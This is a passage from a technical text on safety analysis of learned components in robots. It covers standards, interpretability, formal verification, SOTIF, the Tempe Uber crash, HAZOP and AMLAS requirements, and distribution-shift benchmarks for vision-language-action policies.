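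Safety manuals for learned components can take the same form as those for conventional ones. The International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard, IEC 61508, includes a binding annex on the manual for software elements (IEC, 2010). For bought-in networks, *Enhancing software product lines with machine learning components* (2025) proposes mandatory model cards that list intended uses, out-of-scope uses, performance and known limitations. But the supplier of a network can know less about how it will fail. The maker of a detector mostly knows which tests it failed, while the maker of a switch can work out from its design at what temperature it will stick.

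Failure-rate data are a poor fit. They describe parts that wear out or break at random, and weights do not wear out. A network that misplaces a tube in one image will normally do so again with the same image, so its error rate depends on how often such images come up. Suppose the detector misplaces one clear tube in 10,000 and one tinted tube in 50. In a laboratory where 1% of the tubes are tinted, the error rate is

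0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003.

If half the tubes are tinted, it is about 0.01, or 34 times as high, with the same detector. To address this problem, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a contract for each learned component that describes its failure behaviour in each situation and is updated from use in the field.

A record of use has to meet strict conditions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets out when engineers may treat existing software as "proven in use" for a safety function. The main conditions are:

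- a description of the software and its previous use exists;
- documents cover all the combinations of inputs, sequences and timings that will occur in the new use;
- those combinations occurred with the same relative frequency in the previous use;
- the hardware and the pattern of demands on the software are identical.

The tube detector is not a safety function, but the list is still a good way to judge how much weight to give its supplier's track record. Identical hardware is easy to arrange, but the inputs are hard to document because even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels can take more than 10^19,000 forms. IEC suggests dividing the inputs into groups, but this only helps if the software handles every input in a group the same way, and nobody knows which images a network handles the same way. Conventional image-processing software would have much the same difficulty, so the problem comes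 as much from using camera images as from training. A small network that takes only a few joint angles as input might meet the list's conditions.

Even a successful claim covers only the two lowest safety integrity levels, SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 2 allows the same rate of dangerous failures as performance level d. A record of use also cannot replace figures for random hardware failures, according to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*.

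The Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI technology for safety functions into three classes by how far existing safety practice can cover it. Existing standards apply to Class I. They apply only partly to Class II, which needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, but the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III because its parameters are often "too complex to be understood, analysed and verified". A successor to the Bureau's document is in preparation, and the comment period for the draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

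### What interpretability can add

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which signals inside a network cause which outputs. Most work has been on language and images, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little on robots. According to *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the existing tools do not transfer cleanly to robots because a policy outputs movements instead of readable words, and because researchers have to run the robot again to see what an internal change does.

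Grant and colleagues did this with five vision-language-action models and one policy without language, in more than 420,000 runs, mostly in simulation. They wanted to know whether a policy moves towards the object it is told to pick up or repeats a movement towards where the object used to be. They recorded a policy's internal signals during one task, then wrote them into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position and closed on empty air or on the wrong block.

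An integrator could use this to fill in a missing cause in the HAZOP table. If the technician puts the rack back 10 centimetres to the left, the gripper may close where a tube used to be.

The 99.6% is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers overwrote signals in late layers of the network, where the movement may be nearly complete, so a replay is partly to be expected. They also found some evidence without overwriting signals. After they moved a basket five centimetres, a policy that had reliably put a can of soup into it dropped the can on the floor.

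The share was much lower for two of the other models, 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, so an integrator cannot assume that a finding about one policy applies to another. Finding one cause of failure also does not rule out others. The field is also very young. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), no earlier study had systematically traced how different changes to an instruction affect such a policy's internal computation.

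### What formal verification can prove

Analysts use formal verification to try to rule out failures. They specify a range of inputs and a limit on the output, and a program tries to prove that no input in the range pushes the output past the limit.

Take a toy policy that sets the arm's speed, in metres per second, from the distance *x* to the tube in metres. One neuron computes *a* = 4*x* − 2, another computes *b* = 2*x* − 1, and the speed is *a* − *b*. The analyst wants to prove that the speed stays below 0.25 for every distance from 0.50 to 0.58. Over that range, *a* is at most 0.32 and *b* is at least 0, so the speed is at most 0.32. That bound is too high to prove anything, because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, which never occur together. The program therefore splits the range in two:

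- from 0.50 to 0.54, the speed is at most 0.16 − 0 = 0.16;
- from 0.54 to 0.58, it is at most 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.24.

Both are below 0.25, so the limit holds for every distance in the range, including untested ones. Real tools use tighter bounds, but the best of these tools also use splitting, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what the tools can now handle. On the main set of 3,373 problems, the best tool settled 3,164 within the time limits. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied widely:

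| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a range of states |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is right for ranges of five inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres |
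| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The 94% success rate would not carry over to an arbitrary network, because researchers in the field proposed the problems and developers could tune the tools' settings. The tools can also be wrong. One tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the best tool gave only one such answer.

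The policies that Grant and colleagues studied have between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, so the smallest falls within the range of sizes in the table. Architecture is an obstacle as well as size, because many modern policies are transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks. For this reason, the researchers who proposed the two vision transformers in the table kept them small, about 40,000 times smaller than π0.5. Some larger networks in the competition also contain transformer parts, including image generators that take only five numbers as input. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes transformers and diffusion models, another common design for policies, as "often opaque to current analyzers".

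*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters. For one very small size of input change, the method confirmed the next word in 40% of samples. A narrower safety margin gave 54%, but some of those confirmations were unsound. The wider margin that removed these errors was chosen by trial, so the result is weaker than a proof.

The tools are also limited to properties that engineers can define mathematically. The inputs to the aircraft network describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation with a few numbers. Nobody has a formula for whether a camera image shows a tube. For images, the tools instead prove that small changes to a given picture don't affect the network's output. A technician who wipes the lens will probably move the camera by more than a hundredth of a millimetre, which may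 change the picture more than the proof allows.

The tube arm's policy may be one of the easier cases, since the detector gives it a position instead of a picture. If the network is small, the integrator could try to prove that the policy stays within a speed limit for every tube position on the bench. That would be a white-box result about a trained network, contrary to step 3 of the argument. The proof would not show that the detector reports the right position.

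An integrator could also avoid running a learned policy. *LEAP* (2026) describes Code-Only-as-Policy, a system in which AI coding agents write a library of robot code in advance. The code works out the positions of the robot and the objects from camera images, and no AI model runs while the robot is working. Even if an AI wrote the program, an engineer can read it and trace a bad grip to the line that caused it.

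## Unsafe behaviour when nothing has broken

When an engineer traces a bad grip to a line of code, that line is a fault because it does something its author did not intend. A detector that gets the position of a tinted tube wrong may have no such fault, yet still cause the gripper to close on the rim of a tube of acid. The camera and the processor work, and the network computes exactly what its training produced.

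Classical methods look for parts that break or for departures from what the designer intended. Both searches run into trouble with the tinted tube.

### What failure-based methods leave out

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI. Engineers use them for hardware, where parts fail at random, whereas software errors recur until someone changes the design. For conventional software, engineers therefore rely on strict development methods, assuming that a program's design determines what it does. That assumption does not hold for a learned component, because its design determines only how it learns, not what it learns.

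FMEA is still useful, because parts such as the gripper's spring still weaken with age. A fault tree can include "detector misplaces the tube" as easily as "spring loses tension", but it can't supply the probability of the detector's error or the reason for it. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for defects in single components, as long as it is part of a broader analysis of the whole system, and names STPA among the methods that analysis needs.

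STPA and HAZOP can find hazards when no part has broken, but someone must first state what should happen so that analysts can identify deviations from it. This is easy for the skill "carry", where the arm should not leave until the gripper has closed. It is much harder for the detector, because "report every tube" leaves unclear whether it should report a tube half hidden behind another, a tube white with condensation, or the reflection of a tube in the cell's new screen.

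Developers often choose machine learning for tasks that they cannot fully specify. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, repeat an observation by Salay and Czarnecki that machine learning might not be necessary if someone could write a full specification. Without a full specification of the intended behaviour, an analyst cannot list every deviation from it.

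### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Carmakers ran into this problem before most robot builders did. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), experts revising that standard between 2016 and 2018 saw the need for a second approach. The result was ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). BSI, the British standards body, describes the new standard's subject as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so a robot integrator does not have to follow it, but its concepts also work for a robot cell.

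The central concept is the **functional insufficiency**, which can take two forms:

- an *insufficiency of specification*, where the requirements are incomplete;
- a *performance insufficiency*, where the technology cannot do what the situation demands.

An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a **triggering condition** makes it dangerous. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes ISO's definition of the term: a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

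If the tube detector is poor at finding the edges of tinted plastic, it has a performance insufficiency, and low sun through the laboratory window could be the triggering condition. There is an insufficiency of specification if nobody decided what the detector should report for a tube lying on its side. The triggering condition is then a technician knocking one over.

Triggering conditions are often combinations of factors. *STEAM &amp; MoSAFE* (2023) notes that the condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that helped hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The detector may find tinted tubes in even light and clear tubes in low sun, and fail only on tinted tubes in low sun. An analyst who varies one factor at a time would not find this failure. Ten factors that can each be present or absent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

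Components that don't process camera images can also have insufficiencies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the concept to a car's path planner. The tube arm's policy could have an insufficiency if it learned to cross the holder at a height that clears short tubes but not tall ones.

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. For the tube arm, the four groups might contain the following:

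| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Clear tube in even light | New brand of rack, which the detector happens to handle well |
| **Hazardous** | Tinted tube in low sun | Reflection of a tube in the screen |

The team could not have filled in the right-hand column, because writing a scenario down makes it known. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how hazard identification moves scenarios from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, and how a repair then makes them safe.

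*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's learned pedestrian detector, describes the process in more detail. The developers evaluate the risk of the intended function and, if it is too high, look for triggering conditions. They test the system in the known hazardous scenarios and modify it where it performs badly. Then they look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and finally estimate how likely the system is to meet one they have not found.

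Such an estimate can be far too low if the conditions it combines are linked. Suppose low sun falls on the rack for 5% of the working day. If the technician opens the door at random times, 5% of the openings happen in low sun. But if the technician always empties the holder at the end of the afternoon, nearly all of them do, and the combination is nearly 20 times as common. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO therefore requires analysts to account for such links before arguing that risk is low because exposure is rare.

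### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point without a pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

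The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough. The software then had to classify her and predict where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the lane beside the car's |
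| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Two design rules explain the right-hand column. First, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane, and an unknown object had no goal. Second, the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each time it reclassified a person walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated the person as either stationary or about to travel along the next lane.

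The lost time mattered because the car could have stopped within its own limits if its software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then nearly 50 metres away and moving at about 20 metres per second. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that. The car would have covered about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 metres in total. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first placed her in the car's path, only about 22 metres remained.

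Another rule then took effect, which delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than the limits allowed. The delay was meant to let the software rule out a false alarm or the operator take over. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the crash, not merely reduce its severity. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

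The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a marked crossing. It could still have used the woman's speed and direction to predict her path across the road, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept doing so, which it never did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing cause. The self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management. The board concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limits, including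 its trouble classifying people and predicting their paths.

### What an analysis could have caught

Most of the steps that led to the crash were open to an analyst before the car went on the road.

| Step | What could have revealed it at design time |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crossings have no goal | Test operators had met such people, and their training included them |
| A new classification erases the earlier positions | Asking what the car does if a classification is wrong or changes |
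| Hard braking comes a second late or not at all | The STPA questions about commands that are late or missing |
| Volvo's own emergency brake is off during tests | Checking what each disabled protection had been doing |
| One operator does the work of two | Asking who notices if the operator looks away |
| The software cannot settle on a class for this woman and her bicycle | Probably nothing, short of a test with a similar person and bicycle |

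Only the last row concerns how the software recognized objects. The other rows concern design decisions that engineers could read and question. An analyst needed to know only that the software would sometimes misclassify a pedestrian, not which pedestrians it would misclassify.

This was harder than it looks in hindsight. A full analysis of a self-driving car would contain thousands of rows, and an analyst might have given the row about changing classifications a low priority. But it was foreseeable that people would cross away from marked crossings. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath.

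The operators knew about this scenario, but the part of the design that predicted paths did not account for it. Whether a scenario is "known" in ISO's terms thus depends on whether the information reaches the people who can use it. ISO published the first version of its process in January 2019, ten months after the crash, but a company could have followed it and still left the operators' experience out of the analysis.

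Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions and considers that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. That version also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the two changes alone would have helped. Volvo separately simulated its standard emergency braking system, assuming ideal sensors, in 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

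### Ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard

Smith and colleagues propose a method to use alongside FMEA, because a component's output can be dangerous without being a failure. They ask whether a dangerous output was accurate and whether it was expected, meaning in line with what the developers saw when they validated the component. The combinations of answers give four **hazard contribution modes**. The tube detector examples in the last column are new.

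| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Tube detector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to a lane marking that is no longer valid | Correctly locates a cracked tube that the arm should leave alone |
| Expected with error | Small sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is | Small errors from the lens and the camera mount add up to 12 millimetres |
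| Unexpected and accurate | A drone turns left to avoid a collision, as its rewards allow, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right | Correctly locates a tube that the technician is holding |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Reports the reflection of a tube as a tube |

The accurate modes are the useful addition, because an FMEA of the detector would list a missing or wrong position but probably not a correct one. In the case of the technician's tube, a more accurate detector would only guide the gripper more precisely towards the hand.

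An output can also be dangerous even when it counts as accurate. Suppose the supplier counts a position as accurate if it is within 10 millimetres, but gripping a slim tube requires it to be within 6. An error of 8 millimetres would raise the detector's score in the supplier's tests but still produce a bad grip. Smith and colleagues therefore separate the accuracy limit from the safety limit, and recommend building the safety limit into training and testing.

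The line between expected and unexpected danger is less clear. Smith and colleagues see little difference in how the two cause harm, and separate them mainly because they need different remedies. Developers can prevent much of the expected danger with better data and tests. They rely more on runtime protection against unexpected danger, such as a monitor that rejects outputs beyond a safe limit. The four modes are prompts for an analyst, who still has to think of specific situations such as the technician holding a tube. Smith and colleagues do not claim that the modes are complete.

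### Guide words for data and training

HAZOP can be extended to the work that produced the component. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, do this for an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a learned detector. They apply guide words at three levels:

- the **system**, where "no" applied to the flow of camera data means that the robot stops acting and drifts off course in the current;
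- the **development of the model**, from collecting and labelling data to choosing the settings for training and putting the model into use;
- the **inside of the model**, where the analyst treats groups of layers as parts with a function, such as extracting features from an image.

Some of the guide words are old ones with a new meaning, and others are new. Applied to the pictures that trained the tube detector, they might produce these rows:

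| Guide word | Meaning for a learned component | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Less | Smaller amount of data | Only a few pictures show tinted tubes |
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling instructions do not mention tubes without caps |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or value | A worker draws the box around a reflection |
| Incapable | Some data cannot receive a label | Glare hides the edge of a tube, so the worker draws no box |
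| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data | Someone has planted false pictures in a public collection that the supplier used |

The row for "incapable" shows what the method can add. If workers labelling the pictures skip every tube they cannot see clearly, the network learns that such pictures contain no tube. A HAZOP on the arm's movements would show that a missed tube is dangerous, but it would not trace the miss to the labelling.

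At the innermost level, the method is limited by the opacity of trained networks. One row for the underwater robot lists too few layers as the cause of "wrong outputs" and more layers as the remedy. An engineer cannot tell from this which images will produce wrong outputs, or whether more layers would help with them. Qi and colleagues expect remedies at the higher levels to be easier, and let the analyst skip the innermost level if the higher-level remedies have dealt with every hazard.

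They also admit that the choice of guide words is subjective, and they did not compare the results with an ordinary HAZOP of the same robot. The tube arm's integrator bought the detector and does not know who labelled the pictures or how, so only the supplier can do the part of the analysis that looks most useful.

### A measurable requirement for the tube detector

An integrator who cannot examine the training can still state what the detector has to achieve. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, derives such requirements from the hazards of the whole system. The developers first work out which part of the system's safety depends on the learned component, then turn this into measurable requirements for its performance and robustness (the range of conditions in which the performance must hold). These requirements determine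 what data they need for training and, separately, for the final tests. At each stage, the developers write down the argument and the evidence for it.

For the tube detector, the derivation could go like this:

1. **Start from the hazard.** Acid splashes the technician because the gripper had the tube only by the rim. The fault tree for the cell put this at about one splash in 37 years, with a guessed chance of 1 in 1,000 that a bad grip leads to a fall when the door opens.
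2. **Set a target.** Suppose the laboratory wants the risk ten times lower, or one splash in about 370 years. The cap and the goggles stay as they are, so the chance of a fall from a bad grip must drop to 1 in 10,000.
3. **Assign it to the component.** Assume for simplicity that the policy adds no bad grips of its own, and that every serious detector error leads to a fall. The detector may then make one serious error in 10,000 reports.
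4. **Define the error.** If the gripper holds the tube securely up to 10 millimetres from the ideal point, a serious error is a reported position more than 10 millimetres off.
5. **List the conditions.** The requirement must hold for clear and tinted tubes, full and empty ones, with and without condensation, in lamplight and in low sun, and anywhere on the rack.
6. **Specify the data.** The test set must contain enough pictures of each condition, and the supplier must not have trained on any of them.

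"The detector shall find the tubes" has become a requirement that the detector can fail in a test. If the policy also causes bad grips, the detector and the policy have to share the allowance, which leaves less of it for the detector.

### Does the gap only move into the test data?

A sceptic could object that none of this solves the original problem, which is that nobody could write down what a tube looks like. The engineers specified a percentage and a set of pictures instead, so whoever chooses the pictures decides, perhaps without noticing, what counts as a tube.

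The detector in the earlier example supports this objection. It misplaces one clear tube in 10,000 and one tinted tube in 50, so it just meets the requirement on a test set of clear tubes but fails it if 1% of the pictures show tinted tubes.

Applying the limit to each condition separately, as step 5 does, solves part of the problem. On tinted tubes alone, the detector's error rate is 200 times the limit, however rare those tubes are in the laboratory. The National Academies recommend a similar approach, in which developers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each. This stops training from lowering accuracy in rare cases to raise it in common ones.

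A written list of conditions is also easier to criticize than a network or a folder of pictures. A technician who reads it might point out that tubes from the cold store have frost on them. An Uber operator who read "pedestrians at crossings" could have said that people cross elsewhere. The list can still omit conditions, but people who know nothing about machine learning can find some of the omissions.

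To find more of it, the National Academies advise having teams write the requirements independently and having the testers collect their own data. They regard good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But teams can also agree because they overlooked the same thing, as in the antibiotics study, where both hospital teams left out the missed doses.

The objection still holds for conditions that nobody lists. The National Academies found that a learned component is valid only if its training data cover every important way inputs can vary, and that nobody can check this before the component is in use. A partial remedy for the tube arm is a light barrier on the gripper that measures how high the fingers hold the tube before the arm lifts it. This would catch a bad grip caused by frost, a reflection or something nobody listed, but it would not catch the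 gripper closing on the technician's hand.

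## Behaviour under conditions that differ from training

Frost on a tube is an example of **distribution shift**, a difference between the situations that arise in use and those in a component's training and test data. Some shift is unavoidable for the tube detector because its supplier collected the pictures before this cell existed.

If the laboratory orders more tinted tubes, the integrator can work out the detector's new error rate from the separate results for clear and tinted ones. This does not work for a condition that the test left out. Suppose 2% of the tubes come from the cold store with frost on them, the test pictures show no frost, and the detector misplaces one in 10,000 of the other tubes. If *e* is the error rate on frosted tubes, the overall rate is

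0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × *e*.

The test gives no information about *e*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50.

Tests of robot policies can differ very little from training. Researchers often compare vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for differences in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Most models succeed in more than 95% of these tests.

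### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two policies trained on the same 1,000 demonstrations, in which the tube always stood in the leftmost slot of the rack, could learn different rules. One could learn to move to wherever the camera shows a tube, and the other to move to the leftmost slot. Both would pick up the tube every time in a test with the same layout. If the technician used another slot, the second policy would close the gripper on air or on whatever else was in the leftmost slot. Both rules fit the demonstrations equally well, so which one a policy learns depends on details such as the network's design and its random starting weights.

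Models that score equally on unchanged tasks can perform differently when the tasks change. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of change, applied one at a time and at three strengths. Two of the models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each completed 95% of the unchanged tasks. With the changes, GR00T-N1.7 completed 57.4% and AVA-VLA completed 49.7%.

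Models differed much more than the average shows. When the researchers added a single distracting clause to the instruction, AVA-VLA kept only 1.6% of its normal success rate, while GR00T-N1.7 kept at least about 60%. An integrator who chose between them by their LIBERO scores would have had no reason to expect this difference.

A model that scores higher on unchanged tasks can lose more when conditions change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a model that scores lower than *OpenVLA-OFT* and *UniVLA* on the unchanged tasks. Under visual changes, the new model lost 12.5 percentage points on average, while *OpenVLA-OFT* lost 37.6 and *UniVLA* lost 52.3. The new model's developers made this comparison.

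### How small errors grow

Unlike the tube detector's errors, a policy's errors affect the next picture, because the policy's movements determine what the camera sees.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces the movements in recorded demonstrations, many of which come from people steering the robot by remote control. Skilled operators rarely stray far from a good path, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return to one. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the side, the network receives an image slightly unlike those in the recordings. The next movement is then less reliable and may take the arm further off course.

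Suppose carrying a tube takes 200 movements, and the policy makes an error in one movement out of 1,000. If the arm returns to its path immediately after each error, the average run contains 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 bad movements. If the arm never returns, every movement after the first error is also bad, and the average rises to about 19. In that case, doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple the number of bad movements. Real policies fall somewhere between these extremes. A test on single recorded images would give 99.9% accuracy in both cases.

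*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a related experiment with LingBot-VA, a model that predicts upcoming camera images as well as movements. The model received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and on the group of longest tasks from 98% to 22%. The errors built up in the predicted images instead of the arm's position, but in both cases each output affects the next input.

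### A drone policy analysed by mission phase

STPA normally works from a diagram of what controls what. If a single network turns a drone's sensor readings into movements, the analyst has no inner control structure to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and analyses the policy's behaviour in each.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must put the package down within half a metre of its target. The researchers trained one policy for the whole mission by reinforcement learning, over 20 million time steps. They then used recordings of successful flights to identify three phases:

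1. takeoff and flight to a given point;
2. obstacle avoidance;
3. descent and landing.

They report results only for the second phase. In each test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a target on the other side. The analysis treats "avoid the obstacle" as a single command, although the network gives no command of that kind, and identifies four unsafe control actions:

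- the drone does not avoid an obstacle that it is approaching;
- it makes an avoiding movement when there is no obstacle, and may not recover from it;
- it reacts too late;
- it reacts too weakly to keep a safe distance.

An analyst who had never seen the policy could write this list for any drone that flies among trees. To find out when this policy acts in these ways, the researchers had to fly it in different conditions, 20 times in each.

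| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 19 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 11 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 8 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 18 | 90% |

Even with one tree and no wind, as in the first row, the drone flew closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres allowed, during runs that counted as successes. Flying too close to an obstacle is the first hazard on the study's list. The success rate alone does not show this problem, because a run counts as a success if the drone gets past the tree.

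Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the fourth unsafe action, although the drone also sometimes reacted too strongly in the 9-metre wind. This describes the bad movement but not its cause inside the network. They acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures and cannot guarantee a complete list.

They conclude that the policy is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size. Their results do not support this, because the drone failed once in 20 runs at that wind speed and broke the distance rule in still air. The wind limit is also uncertain, since with so few runs a single failure lowers the success rate from 100% to 95%.

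Training may not explain the whole drop in strong wind. A wind of 18 metres per second is faster than the drone is allowed to fly, so a conventional controller might also perform poorly, but the study did not test one. The study also reports no runs with three trees in wind, and no results for the tests the method calls for with noisy sensors, delayed signals, fog and moving obstacles.

To fix this, the researchers added training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report how the retrained policy performed, citing a lack of space, so it is unclear whether the extra training solved the problem or made the policy worse at something else.

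### Changing the scene around a robot arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of this kind for robot arms. It contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, each made by changing one of seven factors. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules require a policy to train only on the unchanged tasks and attempt each variant once.

The table shows success rates in percent for four models. The results for the two newer ones, π0.5 and NEO-VLA, were reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) by Fan, Diao and colleagues, who developed NEO-VLA.

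| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Layout of the objects | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
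| All variants | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 89.7 |

The two older models performed fairly well when the lighting or background changed, but badly when the camera position or starting pose did. However, some of the camera changes, such as doubling the distance to the scene or moving the camera a long way around it, would not happen by accident in a laboratory cell.

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. OpenVLA-OFT did well on reworded instructions largely because it ignored them. Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, and on one of the four groups of tasks the model did about as well as before. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went on to do the original task.

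Zhou and colleagues found that models also ignore what the camera shows. In one LIBERO task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. Moving the objects cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from over 90% to zero, while π0.5 had a 38% success rate on one group of tasks.

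*LIBERO-VPro* separates the two explanations more clearly. When the researchers covered the target object in the camera images, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of runs, compared with 97.2% normally. When they moved the target and put another object in its usual place, success fell to 22.3%. Without this second result, the first could pass for robustness. They repeated the second test on a real arm, with ten runs for each of two tasks. π0.5 succeeded in one of the 20 runs, compared with all 20 under normal conditions.

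A tube arm that behaved this way would close its gripper on whatever is in the usual slot, including a technician's finger. An analyst could list that hazard without these experiments, but would probably rate it as unlikely for a model that succeeds 97% of the time.

### Small changes and combinations

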